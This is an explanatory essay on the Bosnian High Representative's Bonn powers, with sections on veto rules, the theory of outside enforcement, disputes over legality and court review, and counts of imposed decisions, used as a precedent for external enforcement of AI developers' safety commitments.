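# The High Representative in Bosnia as a precedent for external enforcement of AI safety commitments

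## Why might rivals who share power need an outside enforcer?

The High Representative for Bosnia and Herzegovina is the international official who oversees the civilian side of the Dayton Agreement, the 1995 peace agreement that ended the Bosnian war and contains the country's constitution. Since December 1997, the High Representative has been able to put laws into force by signing them and to dismiss elected politicians. These are known as the Bonn powers, after the city where an international conference endorsed them. The High Representative is appointed by the Steering Board of the Peace Implementation Council, a group of states and organisations, but the board's members do not always agree. Christian Schmidt announced his resignation in May 2026, and Xinhua's *International body fails to agree on new BiH High Representative* (2026) describes a two-day Steering Board meeting in June that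 ended without a successor. In mid-July, according to the Bosnian broadcaster Federalna's *Ambasadori UO PIC-a* (2026), the board's ambassadors were still looking for a candidate they could all accept, and Louis Crishock was acting High Representative.

Bosnia is therefore a long trial of outside enforcement, an idea that also comes up in AI governance. Companies that build powerful AI models make promises about safety, and some people doubt that the companies will keep them unless an outside body can overrule their decisions. Such a body might face the two problems that critics see in Bosnia: politicians who expect an outsider to decide for them may stop taking responsibility, and the outsider's authority may be only as strong as the foreign governments behind it.

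The choice of Bosnia's flag is a small example of the High Representative's power. Under the constitution, parliament was to decide the country's symbols and the presidency was to approve them, but two years after the war the representatives of the three main peoples still could not agree on a design. The Croatian news agency Hina (1998) reported that on 12 January 1998 Carlos Westendorp, then High Representative, appointed a commission of seven Bosnian intellectuals to propose a flag by the end of the month and promised a decision by 15 February. The House of Representatives voted on 4 February, with sixteen members supporting the leading design, sixteen abstaining and one voting against.

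Westendorp put the flag law into force the same day. In his letter to the country's leaders, *Decision imposing the Law on the Flag of BiH* (Westendorp 1998), he regretted that the delegates had lacked the courage to decide. He reasoned that the abstentions of the main Serb and Croat parties did not amount to opposition, which gave him "sufficient legitimacy" to decide for them. He changed the shades of blue and yellow to match the flag of the Council of Europe, said his office would have the new flag raised at the Winter Olympics in Nagano, and told parliament he expected it to adopt the law at its next session. This was an imposed decision, meaning that it took effect on the High Representative's signature, without a local vote in its favour.

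### How Bosnia's vetoes work

Bosnia's constitution largely explains why its parliament could not choose a flag even though only one member voted against it. The constitution is a power-sharing pact, an agreement under which rival groups govern jointly, usually with guaranteed posts and vetoes for each. A group that expects to lose every ordinary majority vote has good reason to insist on such terms before it lays down its weapons.

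The *Constitution of Bosnia and Herzegovina*, as published by the Office of the High Representative, recognises three "constituent peoples", the Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs, and mentions everyone else as "Others". It also divides the country into two self-governing Entities. Most people in Republika Srpska are Serbs, and most in the Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina are Bosniaks or Croats. The central state has a short list of responsibilities, including foreign policy, customs and monetary policy, and everything the constitution does not expressly give to the state belongs to the Entities.

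A three-member presidency heads the state. Voters in the Federation elect a Bosniak and a Croat, and voters in Republika Srpska elect a Serb. The three are supposed to seek consensus, but two can outvote the third. The outvoted member then has three days to declare the decision destructive of a vital interest of his or her Entity. A declaration by the Serb member goes to the assembly of Republika Srpska, and one by the Bosniak or Croat member goes to that group's delegates in the Federation's upper house. If two-thirds of the assembly or of those delegates confirm the declaration within ten days, the decision does not take effect.

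Every law must pass both chambers of parliament. The House of Representatives has 42 members, 28 from the Federation and 14 from Republika Srpska. Under a rule known as entity voting, a majority there should include at least a third of the votes from each Entity. If it does not, the chair and deputy chairs have three days to find a compromise. If they fail, the majority prevails unless at least two-thirds of the members from either Entity voted against. Ten of the 14 members from Republika Srpska can therefore stop a law that the other 32 members support.

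The House of Peoples is smaller, with five Bosniaks, five Croats and five Serbs. Entity voting applies there too, and each people also has a vital-interest veto. Three of a people's five delegates can declare a proposal destructive of that people's vital interest. The proposal then needs a majority among the delegates of each people separately, so the same three can block it. If most delegates of another people object to the use of the veto, a commission of three has five days to settle the matter. If it fails, the matter goes to the Constitutional Court, which checks only whether the procedure was regular. The president of the European Court of Human Rights appoints three of that court's nine judges, so the written constitution already gives outsiders a role in settling disputes. More crudely, three delegates from any one people can stop all business by staying away, because the chamber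 cannot meet without at least three from each.

A veto does harm mainly when the group that holds it is content for nothing to happen, so deadlock is not certain. In Bosnia, the allocation of powers matters more than the voting rules. The Entities keep every power not given to the state, so a party that wants a weak state gets much of what it wants whenever parliament fails to act. It has little reason to compromise instead of using its veto.

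Power-sharing in Bosnia has a poor record. Writing for the EU Institute for Security Studies in 2010, Bart Szewczyk described a deadlock that prevented progress on any substantive issue. By then High Representatives had taken nearly 900 decisions. Some observers believed these held Bosnia together, while others thought they did serious damage to its politics. In *The High Representative in Bosnia-Herzegovina* (2022), Dijkstra and Raadschelders blame a lack of collaboration between the three main ethnic groups and call the country, at best, a controlled democracy.

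### Why rivals cannot simply promise

Political scientists have an explanation for why rivals who share power might need an outside enforcer that doesn't depend on hatred or bad politicians. It starts with the puzzle of why two sides go to war when both could do better by dividing what they dispute. Suppose they dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning it by force, and each would lose 20 by fighting. Each can then expect 30 from a war, so any division that gives both sides more than 30, such as an even split, is better for both.

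Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that the usual explanations are inadequate. For example, the lack of a world government to prevent wars does not explain why two governments would pass up a deal that both prefer. One explanation Fearon accepts is that each side has private information about its strength and a motive to misrepresent it. Another is the commitment problem: the two sides cannot reach a bargain that would suit both because at least one would have an incentive to break it later. In the example above, an even split is worthless to a side that expects the other to use its half to seize the rest next year. Even if both sincerely want peace when they sign, each has to judge what the other will want afterwards.

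Fearon was less convinced by a third possibility, that some things cannot be divided. A country has only one national flag, for example, but rivals could draw lots for it or compensate the loser with something else, if each trusted the other to honour the result. Powell (2006) later argued that these cases are commitment problems too.

Fearon was writing about states, but Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, argued that the problem is much worse inside a country. Two states that make peace keep their armies, so each can still defend itself if the other cheats. The parties to a civil war have to merge into one state with one army, so carrying out the agreement takes away their means of enforcing it. Even if they disarm slowly and in matching steps, at some point each becomes unable to survive an attack, and each knows that the other can wait for that point. New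 courts and police forces do little to reassure them, because their first staff come from the warring sides. Robert Mugabe, then a guerrilla leader in Rhodesia, said that he would rather let the white government keep every seat in parliament while his side held the army than the reverse.

An external enforcer is a body outside an agreement's parties that can make them keep it. In Walter's theory, this third party makes cheating less worthwhile and protects each side while it is weak. Its promise to do so must be believable, so it needs its own interest in the outcome, enough force to punish whichever side cheats, and some visible sign of resolve, such as troops already in place.

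### The evidence on outside guarantees

Walter tested the theory on 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. A settlement counted as a success only if it lasted five years. A guarantee could range from a leader's public promise to intervene, to a deployment of at least 500 soldiers, to a force of 10,000 or more.

| | Wars | Ended in a successful settlement |
|---|---|---|
| With an outside guarantee | 6 | 6 (100%) |
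| Without one | 35 | 2 (6%) |

The two exceptions, Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, fit the theory rather well because the parties had no organised armies to dissolve, so they never had to go through a period of being defenceless. Ethnic division and the presence of a mediator, two popular explanations at the time, had no clear connection with success. Longer and bloodier wars were somewhat more likely to end in a settlement, but once talks had begun, a war's length and death toll no longer predicted whether the talks would succeed.

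A later book, Walter's *Committing to Peace*, extends the period to 1992 and shows that rivals in civil wars had more trouble carrying out a bargain than reaching one. Of the negotiations in those years, 62 per cent produced a signed bargain, but the parties never implemented almost half of those bargains.

The six-out-of-six success rate may overstate the effect of guarantees, because governments choose which wars to enter. If they offer guarantees only where peace is likely anyway, guarantees and peace will go together even when the guarantees do nothing. Walter anticipated this objection and tried two checks. The first made the comparison fairer by dropping the 24 wars in which nobody negotiated. Among the remaining seventeen, all six negotiations with a guarantee succeeded, compared with two of the eleven without one. The gap is still large, but this check cannot rule out that guarantors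 picked the six most promising negotiations.

The second check was to look in individual cases for signs that guarantees mattered to the negotiators. In Uganda in 1985, the two sides agreed to share the army and the government and asked four countries for a peacekeeping force. Britain and Canada declined, and the deal was never carried out. In Chad in 1979, a neutral African force did not arrive on schedule, and the new unity government collapsed within months. Both cases fit the theory, but they fit the objection equally well, since Britain and Canada may have declined because they expected the Uganda agreement to fail. Dwyer (2017) wrote in *Window for Peace* that nobody had yet systematically studied how such guarantees come about.

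The way guarantees were counted is also a problem, and it matters more for Bosnia. Chad was promised a force, yet its war is not listed among those with a guarantee. By Walter's own account, very large foreign armies counted as a guarantee "if they brought peace to an otherwise war-torn state". Rules like these make success part of the definition of a guarantee. The perfect score is best read as a finding about guarantors who arrived and stayed. It does not show how often promised outside help is actually delivered.

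Five years is also a short time. Lebanon's 1958 settlement is one of the six successes, but civil war broke out there again in 1975. Lebanon's 1976 settlement is another, although historians usually date the end of that war to 1990. Southern Sudan, at peace from 1972, returned to war in 1983. So half of the guaranteed settlements gave way to large-scale fighting within two decades. Later research that measured how long peace lasts is more favorable to outside involvement. The political scientist Virginia Page Fortna reported in 2004 that peacekeepers tended to go to the harder cases, and that peace nevertheless lasted longer where they went. If that is right, peacekeeping looks less effective than it is because peacekeepers go to the harder cases.

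Walter did not expect outside force to sustain a settlement indefinitely. Outside soldiers get the parties through the dangerous transition, and after that the peace depends on political institutions acceptable to each side. Outside force and political institutions could partly substitute for each other. Only the Ethiopian emperor's personal promise backed Sudan's 1972 agreement, but the agreement gave the south its own government and half the posts in the army's southern command. Lebanon's 1958 agreement contained little more than a four-man coalition cabinet, but 14,000 American troops supported it.

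Bosnia is missing from the 1997 data because its peace was too recent. It had both elaborate power-sharing and a large foreign force under NATO command. But the guarantee in this research is one of physical safety, which in Bosnia was the job of the soldiers and not of the High Representative, who commands no troops. Research on ceasefires and disarmament cannot settle the separate question of whether an outsider should also write the laws of a country whose institutions are deadlocked.

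### When breaking a pact pays

A small example with invented numbers illustrates the role of an enforcer and its backers. Two parties have signed a pact, and each can keep or break it. The table gives a party's payoff for each combination.

| | The other party keeps the pact | The other party breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the pact | 3 | 0 |
| Break the pact | 5 | 1 |

Each party does better by breaking the pact, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other keeps the pact, and 1 instead of 0 if the other breaks it. Both therefore break the pact and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping it.

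Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly may not need an outside enforcer, because each can threaten to end all cooperation after a single breach. A party that breaks the pact then gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. If it values the next round at least half as much as the present one, it does at least as well by keeping the pact. Many agreements survive this way. But the threat doesn't work if the first breach leaves the victim unable to retaliate, as can happen to a rebel army that has handed in its weapons.

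Now add an external enforcer that penalises whoever breaks the pact. Breaking it alone brings a gain of 2, so it stops paying once the expected penalty reaches 2. Three things determine that figure:

expected penalty = probability of detection × probability that the backers act × size of the penalty

The backers are the governments that give the enforcer outside support, meaning money, troops, sanctions and political backing. If the penalty is 4 and the probability of detection is 0.9, the expected penalty is 3.6 times the probability that the backers act. It reaches 2 when that probability is about 0.56.

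| Probability that backers act | Expected penalty | Payoff from breaking the pact alone | Payoff if both keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.24 | 1.76 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 2.16 | 2.84 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 3.20 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 4.10 | 3 |

Between the first row and the second, the enforcer loses a third of its backing, but both parties still keep the pact, so the institution would look healthy to an observer. A much smaller loss after that changes the outcome. Just below 0.56, one party breaks the pact and the other keeps it, because a party whose rival has broken the pact still does better to keep it than to risk the penalty as well. Below about 0.28, both parties break it.

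Better monitoring adds little protection. Even with perfect detection, the backers would still have to act half the time. Doubling the penalty would halve the required probability of their acting to 0.28, but governments that hesitate over a mild sanction will probably hesitate longer over a severe one.

In real politics the cutoff will be less sharp, because nobody knows the true probability that foreign governments will act. Each party will rely on its own guess, and a bold party will test the enforcer before a cautious one does. The parties base these guesses on what governments say and do in public. Walter thought multilateral guarantees were weaker than those of a single state because any wavering among the members is a signal to the parties.

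### Reporting, punishing and deciding

The enforcer in the example only punishes. Other outside bodies do less than that, and the High Representative can do more.

Some outside enforcers only inspect and publish what they find. This makes violations more likely to be detected, but leaves the consequences to others. The High Representative began close to this role. Peace Accords Matrix's *Verification/Monitoring Mechanism*, part of a database on how parties carry out peace agreements, describes the original task in 1995 as monitoring the settlement and coordinating the civilian agencies working in Bosnia. Reporting can be enough where a bad report would damage a party's standing with, for example, voters or lenders. Walter expected little from observers without force behind them when the rivals were armed.

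An enforcer that punishes uses fines, sanctions, dismissal or force against parties that break the pact. The parties still choose whether to comply and remain responsible for that choice. But punishment requires an offence, and a deadlock may not involve one. The sixteen members who abstained on the flag broke no rule, yet their votes left the country without a flag.

An enforcer that decides in the parties' place needs nobody's cooperation to produce a law, and it does not have to establish who was at fault. Westendorp first used this power seven weeks before the flag decision. Parliament had failed to approve a citizenship law that was part of the agreement reached in Bonn, so he ordered the law to take effect on an interim basis on 1 January 1998 (Hina 1997). The High Representative in Bosnia can both punish officials by dismissing them and enact laws without the parties' vote, but another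 institution could have one of these powers without the other.

Deciding is also the most intrusive of these powers, but somebody still has to carry out the decision. After the new flag became law, a meeting of Bosnia's joint military committee broke up, and Westendorp had to rule, in *Decision on the flying of the flag of BiH*, that the common institutions must display the flag on any building where they met. He sent his own staff to visit the buildings.

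### The same incentive among AI developers

An AI developer here means a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, and a safety commitment is its promise, voluntary or legally binding, to test, limit, delay or withhold a model under stated conditions. Several developers have made such promises. Suppose two competitors each promise to hold back a new model until it passes certain tests. If both wait, neither loses ground, but if only one waits, its rival may take customers, investors and the best researchers. Each therefore has a reason to cut the tests short and to suspect the other of doing so. A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's argument to states that compete to build superintelligent AI, where the loser might fear for its security. The argument fits companies less well, because a developer that keeps its word while a rival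 cheats loses business but usually survives to respond in the next round, as a disarmed militia may not. A developer that is frightened enough of an accident may even prefer to wait alone, in which case the example's payoffs do not apply to it. Other features of the industry make the problem harder than in the example. Testing happens inside the company, so the chance of detecting a breach could be far below 0.9. And a developer that expects the first company past some threshold to stay ahead for good has little reason to care about the next round.

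## How did the High Representative gain the power to impose laws, and who can review it?

No clause of the Dayton Agreement expressly allows the High Representative to make a law or dismiss an official. The mandate is in the agreement's *Annex 10*, as published by the Office of the High Representative. Its five signatories (the Republic of Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia and the two Entities) request a High Representative "to facilitate the Parties' own efforts" and to coordinate the civilian agencies. Most of the listed tasks are modest, such as monitoring the settlement, keeping in touch with the parties, attending donors' meetings and reporting to foreign governments.

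Two phrases in Annex 10 turned out to matter most. One gives the High Representative the task to "facilitate, as the High Representative judges necessary, the resolution of any difficulties" in civilian implementation. The other, in Article V, makes the High Representative "the final authority in theater regarding interpretation of this Agreement". "In theater" is a military term for on the ground, so nobody in Bosnia can overrule the High Representative's reading. But "this Agreement" means only Annex 10. The constitution is a separate annex, and its own court interprets it. The UN Security Council confirmed Article V in Resolution 1031, the day after the peace agreement entered into force. The European Court of Human Rights noted this in *Berić and Others v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2007), a case about dismissed officials.

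### From broadcasters to laws

Carl Bildt, the first High Representative, had no power to force a decision. Paddy Ashdown, who took up the post in 2002, told the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law that Bildt and, at first, his successor Westendorp were stuck for two years in "sterile negotiation", often with the politicians responsible for the war (*Speech by the High Representative, Paddy Ashdown, to the Venice Commission*, 2004).

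The first real change came in May 1997, when the Steering Board's foreign ministers met at Sintra in Portugal. They kept the existing arrangement on most subjects. For example, if Bosnia had not passed laws on citizenship and passports by 1 August, the High Representative was to recommend action to the board. The Peace Implementation Council's *PIC Sintra Declaration* (1997) went further on the media, which Annex 10 does not mention. It gave the High Representative "the right to curtail or suspend" media outlets and programmes that persistently and blatantly contravened the peace agreement.

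The High Representative still needed someone to carry out a suspension. On 30 August, according to NATO's *Statement by the North Atlantic Council* (1997), the alliance agreed that its troops could act against broadcasters at the High Representative's request. A month later SRT, the broadcaster of Republika Srpska, showed a press conference by Louise Arbour, the chief prosecutor of the war crimes tribunal in The Hague. Editors in Pale had added a commentary calling the tribunal a political stratagem against the Serbs, according to the Office of the High Representative's *OHR BiH TV News Summary, 01 Oct. 1997* (1997). SRT apologised and broadcast the press conference again. This was "too little too late", according to the Office's *NATO Secretary-General and SACEUR at the request of the HR authorised SFOR* (1997), and on 1 October soldiers seized four transmitters, which were then to carry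 programmes from SRT's studio in Banja Luka.

Westendorp's office based the seizure on the Sintra paragraph. NATO's Secretary General was a little more cautious, citing Sintra in *Statement by the Secretary General, Dr. Javier Solana on the SFOR Operation* (Solana, 1997) but adding that SRT had violated an agreement of 2 September. Solana also said that NATO's supreme commander had directed the operation. Annex 10 gives the High Representative no authority over the troops, so Westendorp could only request the operation. Still, foreign ministers had now declared a power that Annex 10 does not mention, and a High Representative had used it.

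Westendorp soon drew a broader conclusion. Knoll (2007), in *Bosnia*, a legal study of the High Representative's authority, quotes a magazine interview from 30 November 1997 in which Westendorp said that "Annex 10 even gives me the possibility to interpret my own authorities and powers". Ten days later the Peace Implementation Council met in Bonn and agreed. In the Peace Implementation Council's *PIC Bonn Conclusions*, it "welcomes the High Representative's intention" to use the final authority over interpretation to make "binding decisions, as he judges necessary" on three sets of issues:

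- when and where the common institutions meet, and who chairs them;
- interim measures where the parties cannot agree, which last until the presidency or the Council of Ministers, Bosnia's cabinet, adopts a decision consistent with the peace agreement;
- other measures to carry out the agreement and keep the common institutions running, including action against officials who miss meetings without good cause or whom the High Representative finds in breach of their commitments.

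The third item is the basis for dismissals. The basis for imposing laws is less obvious, because the word "law" does not appear in the passage and both bodies that can end an interim measure are executive ones. But elsewhere in the document, the council demanded that Bosnia adopt laws on citizenship, travel documents and the Council of Ministers by 15 December, and announced that the High Representative would otherwise take "appropriate measures". It is hard to see what those measures could be other than imposing the laws himself. According to Peace Accords Matrix, Westendorp imposed the citizenship law on 16 December.

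Westendorp's office told reporters that the Bonn conference had strengthened the High Representative's "existing mandate" to allow "binding arbitration". The Office of the High Representative's *Statement to the Media* (1997) adds that the council's members had promised to back the use of these powers. The Independent reported that when journalists asked whether Bosnia was now a protectorate, the German foreign minister said no and Westendorp said "not yet".

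The council extended the power over officials a year later in Madrid. It acknowledged that leaders whom the High Representative bars from office may also lose the right to run in elections or hold party posts "until further notice".

### How an imposed law takes effect

The law that created Bosnia's border police shows the procedure. The presidency proposed a draft in November 1999, but parliament failed to adopt it. On 13 January 2000 the next High Representative, Wolfgang Petritsch, signed a short decision with the full text of the law attached. *Decision imposing the Law on State Border Service* (Petritsch, 2000) cited Annex 10 and the Bonn conclusions, put the law into force immediately and ordered the official gazettes of the state and both Entities to publish it. The state gazette did so on 26 January, thirteen days after the law took effect.

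The law was formally interim, lasting until parliament adopted it "without amendments and no conditions attached". It had no expiry date, so it would stay in force if parliament did nothing. The condition for ending it was also stricter than the Bonn wording, which lets any local decision consistent with the peace agreement end an interim measure.

High Representatives accepted some limits. Ashdown held that nobody could impose reforms that moved powers from the Entities to the state, because the state constitution required the Entities' consent. He also held that only parliament could amend that constitution. The Entities' own constitutions had no such protection, and High Representatives amended them by decree.

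### The dispute over legality

Critics argue that a council of states cannot enlarge a mandate created by treaty. Some premises of this argument are much stronger than others. Both sides accept the first premise, that a High Representative has only the powers granted by the parties to Annex 10 or by the Security Council.

The critics also argue that Annex 10 contains no power to legislate or dismiss. Knoll points to its verbs, such as "monitor", "facilitate" and "report", and concludes that the annex is not the true source of the Bonn powers. The High Representative's lawyers relied instead on the authority to interpret. In a brief to Bosnia's Constitutional Court, the Office of the High Representative (2001) stated that the High Representative "has interpreted his powers to include the power to enact legislation". That reading is strained, because facilitating the resolution of a difficulty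 normally means helping others resolve it, and the parties had asked for help with their "own efforts".

Somebody must have the last word on what Annex 10 means, and the parties chose the High Representative, as a defender can point out. But a final interpretation can still be wrong, just as a supreme court can misread a statute in a ruling that binds everyone. If Article V permitted any interpretation, there would have been little point in listing the High Representative's tasks.

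Annex 10 gives the Peace Implementation Council no role, and none of the annex's five signatories sits on the council's Steering Board. Defenders answer that the council granted no new powers at Bonn and only welcomed the use of existing ones. But Westendorp's office announced the next day that Bonn had strengthened the mandate. The European Court of Human Rights later took a middle position, writing that the original powers "were not fully clear" and that the council had "elaborated" on them.

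On the treaty's wording alone, the critics have the better case. But their conclusion also assumes that the Security Council did not supply the missing authority, and this is their weakest premise. When the Council acts under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to peace, it can bind member states even where another treaty conflicts with its decision. Lawyers disagree about its first response to Bonn, Resolution 1144 of 19 December 1997. The European Court wrote that the resolution endorsed the Bonn conclusions, while Knoll wrote that it "merely" welcomed them. The Council was clearer in Resolution 1174 of June 1998, where it acted under Chapter VII and reaffirmed that the High Representative may "make binding decisions as he judges necessary" on the issues elaborated at Bonn. Later resolutions repeated this.

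From June 1998, it no longer matters much whether a council of states could have enlarged the mandate by itself. The extent of the mandate is still unclear, because the Security Council referred back to the Bonn conclusions, whose categories are vague. The earliest decisions have the weakest legal support, since Westendorp imposed the citizenship law three days before even Resolution 1144 and the flag law four months before Resolution 1174.

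Defenders also cite years of local compliance. The gazettes printed imposed laws and the courts treated them as law. Under general treaty law, the parties' later practice can help settle what a treaty means if it shows that they agree on it. Compliance is rather weak evidence of agreement here, because officials who resisted could lose their jobs, and members of parliament from Republika Srpska challenged the border law less than a month after Petritsch signed it.

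Much of the writing on these questions is advocacy. *The High Representative's Assault on Judicial Independence* is a paper by the government of Republika Srpska, whose leaders have long opposed the Bonn powers. In court briefs, the High Representative argues the other side. Republika Srpska's separate claim that Christian Schmidt was never validly appointed would not affect the decisions of earlier High Representatives.

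### What the Constitutional Court could review

Eleven members of the House of Representatives challenged the border law in the Constitutional Court in February 2000, in case U 9/00. They argued that neither Annex 10 nor the Bonn conclusions allowed anyone to impose a law without a vote in parliament, and that the law took powers from the Entities.

The Constitutional Court of Bosnia and Herzegovina (2000) refused to rule on the first argument but accepted the second for review. It reasoned that the High Representative has a "functional duality", acting under an international mandate and also in place of a national authority. The judges compared this with the Allied administrations in Germany and Austria after the Second World War. They held that they could not review the mandate or the High Representative's use of it. But the border law was a law of Bosnia and Herzegovina, so they could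 review its content against the constitution, as they could for any other law. Parliament could also amend all or part of it, whatever Petritsch's decision said about amendments.

The court then upheld the law by seven votes to two. Judge Snežana Savić, one of the dissenters, objected that the majority had not first asked whether a competent body had passed the law by the correct procedure, as a court normally does before reviewing a law's content. In her view, this act came from an institution outside the constitution, so it was not a law in the formal sense and the court had no jurisdiction over it. The objection is logically strong, but her approach would have left imposed laws with no judicial check, while the majority secured at least a partial one.

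That check may have been weak in practice. Joseph Marko, an Austrian judge who sat in the case, is quoted in the Republika Srpska government's paper as writing that review rested on a "tacit consensus" that the court "will always confirm the merits of his legislation". The government had an obvious interest in using the quotation, but Marko had no interest in belittling a court on which he had served. In 2005 Ashdown, by contrast, promised to withdraw any measure that the court found unconstitutional and, according to Knoll, claimed to be the first High Representative to promise this. Review still depended on the High Representative's consent, and the judges did not ask whether there had been a good enough reason to bypass parliament.

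### The dismissals of June 2004

Imposed laws were subject to some form of review, but Ashdown told the Venice Commission that dismissals fell under the High Representative's "international" powers, which no court in Bosnia could examine.

The largest test of this distinction began on 29 June 2004, when Ashdown dismissed a group of officials in Republika Srpska for failing to help catch war crimes suspects. The best known was Dragan Kalinić, speaker of the Entity's assembly and leader of the Serb Democratic Party. Knoll writes that Ashdown removed Kalinić "along with 59 other individuals", sixty in all, though this is a scholar's summary and not a count of the signed decisions. The *Berić* case had 26 applicants because it included only the officials who complained to the European Court, some of whom were dismissed later that year, up to 16 December.

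The decisions quoted in that case immediately removed the applicants from all public and party positions and barred them indefinitely from holding such posts or standing for election. The stated reasons were largely collective. Nine years after the war, people in authority were still helping suspects stay at large in Republika Srpska, and Ashdown held the applicants "derivatively culpable" for the failure of its institutions. According to Knoll, Kalinić also lost the pay attached to his posts, and nobody presented evidence of wrongdoing to an independent authority.

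Ashdown made "no apology" for the dismissals. He told the Venice Commission in October that the authorities of Republika Srpska had not arrested any war crimes suspects since the end of the war, and that the courts were too weak to deal with obstruction. He conceded that dismissals deprived people of rights under the European Convention on Human Rights, such as the right to stand for election, but argued that an exceptional and temporary restriction was acceptable for the sake of the peace agreement. He added that most of the recent bans would end automatically once Republika Srpska cooperated fully with the tribunal.

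The Venice Commission (2005) agreed with much of this in its opinion the following March. It found that the Bonn powers had benefited Bosnia, that the dismissals had a legitimate aim, and that courts could not realistically have controlled them just after the war. But it regarded the powers as emergency powers, which have to end with the emergency. Its main concern was that a political official, neither a judge nor elected by Bosnians, could end a career without a fair hearing or an appeal. The commission wanted the powers phased out and, until then, each dismissal to require the consent of a panel of independent lawyers. The panel would need new rules, because the Bonn conclusions were too imprecise for it to judge whether a particular dismissal was justified. Ashdown told Bosnia's parliament that he substantially agreed with the report (*Speech by the High Representative and European Union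 Special Representative, Paddy Ashdown*).

The commission's opinion was only advice. Kalinić and Milorad Bilbija, a dismissed intelligence official, sought a remedy in the lower courts, failed, and turned to the Constitutional Court. In case AP-953/05, decided in July 2006 and published in February 2007, the court again declined to review the High Representative's decisions. It considered instead whether Bosnia had given the two men an effective remedy, as Article 13 of the European Convention requires. It found that Bosnia had violated this requirement and ordered the state to correct the violation. Directing the order at Bosnia rather than the High Representative was ingenious, but the order was nearly impossible to obey, because Bosnia could at most raise the matter with the international bodies that appoint the High Representative.

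Ashdown's successor, Christian Schwarz-Schilling, responded on 23 March 2007 with the *Order on the Implementation of the Decision of the Constitutional Court*. Despite its title, the order did little to implement the decision. It required Bosnia's presidency to send the issues the court had raised to the High Representative, as chair of the Steering Board, so complaints about the office would go to the office itself. It treated any attempt to set up domestic review of decisions made under the international mandate as undermining the peace agreement. Courts had to reject any case challenging a High Representative's decision unless the High Representative consented, and no court could review the order itself.

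Schwarz-Schilling argued that the Security Council backed the dismissals and that its decisions prevail over Bosnia's other treaty obligations. This argument may justify shielding the dismissals from Bosnian courts, but it is a weaker basis for treating a court's attempt to provide a remedy as obstruction. Knoll concluded that the order exceeded the Bonn powers. The European Stability Initiative argued in *Legal Dynamite* that the office had squandered whatever moral credibility it still had.

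The European Court of Human Rights was the last court to which the dismissed officials could turn. In October 2007 it unanimously declared the 26 applications in *Berić* inadmissible. It reasoned that the Security Council had kept "effective overall control", because the Council had delegated its own powers to the High Representative explicitly and within defined limits, and received regular reports. The court therefore considered the dismissals to be, in principle, acts of the United Nations. Its jurisdiction covers the European states that have joined the convention, not the UN. It also held that accepting an international administration on its territory did not by itself make Bosnia responsible.

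The ruling helps those who defend the legality of the Bonn powers, because the judges described the High Representative as exercising "lawfully delegated" powers. But they said this while explaining why they could not hear the case, and they never examined whether any individual dismissal was justified. Their finding that the Security Council kept control is also open to doubt, because a single permanent member could veto an end to the mandate. The judges acknowledged this but did not think it changed the result.

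After *Berić*, a dismissed official could still ask the High Representative to lift the ban. By March 2007 this had happened in fifty cases. Ashdown had lifted the bans on six of the *Berić* applicants in November 2005, after they swore to respect the constitution. They did not automatically get their old jobs back, and they had no right to compensation.

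## What did imposed decisions achieve, and where did they fail?

Published counts of the High Representative's decisions disagree, partly because the Office of the High Representative also lists the lifting of a dismissed official's ban as a decision. Its list, *Decisions of the High Representative*, has about 933 entries, including some notices, corrections and reversals. Szewczyk sorted the decisions by year in a 2010 study for the EU Institute for Security Studies. Franić made a rival count in *"Bonski sustav" u Bosni i Hercegovini* (2013) while working at Croatia's embassy in Bosnia.

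| Year | EUISS | Franić |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 1 | 1 |
| 1998 | 29 | 29 |
| 1999 | 90 | 100 |
| 2000 | 86 | 85 |
| 2001 | 54 | 49 |
| 2002 | 153 | 149 |
| 2003 | 96 | 77 |
| 2004 | 158 | 158 |
| 2005 | 91 | 93 |
| 2006 | 57 | 57 |
| 2007 | 37 | 37 |
| 2008 | 12 | 12 |
| 2009 | 31 | 32 |
| 2010 | – | 10 |
| 2011 | – | 10 |
| Total | 895 | 899 |

The entire gap for 1999 is in decisions on property and the return of refugees. One researcher might count that year's large package of property laws as a single decision and another as several. Most of the gap for 2003 comes from measures against people suspected of helping war crimes suspects. *Travails of the European Raj* (Knaus and Martin, 2003) gives 31 decisions for 1998, 54 for 2001 and 153 for 2002. The last two figures match Szewczyk's. The 1998 figure is two higher than his, but the paper doesn't list the 31 decisions, so the extra two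 are hard to trace. Peace Accords Matrix gives 86 for both 2000 and 2001, and the second figure looks like a copying mistake.

Dismissals are harder to count. Franić's total includes 187 removals and suspensions, but at least 70 of these reversed earlier ones, including all 22 in 2006. The OHR also filed 70 dismissals from 2004 under a different heading, so the two corrections happen to cancel out. One person can also account for several entries. OHR's *Office of the High Representative Documents*, an archive list up to April 2001, has three for Drago Tokmačija, the deputy mayor of Drvar. Westendorp removed him in April 1998 and barred him from party posts in January 1999, and Petritsch annulled his election to the board of a privatisation agency that November. Drvar's mayor, Mile Marčeta, has no entry. Petritsch and another international official replaced him in 1999, but the OHR announced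 this in a press release, which praised his work for returning refugees.

The next table uses Franić's totals for each High Representative up to 2011 and OHR's list for Schmidt. The monthly averages are approximate and start from the Bonn conference.

| High Representative | Decisions | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Carlos Westendorp | 80 | 4 |
| Wolfgang Petritsch | 242 | 7 |
| Paddy Ashdown | 430 | 10 |
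| Christian Schwarz-Schilling | 66 | 4 |
| Miroslav Lajčák | 30 | 1.4 |
| Valentin Inzko (to 2011) | 51 | 1.5 |
| Christian Schmidt | 25 | 0.4 |

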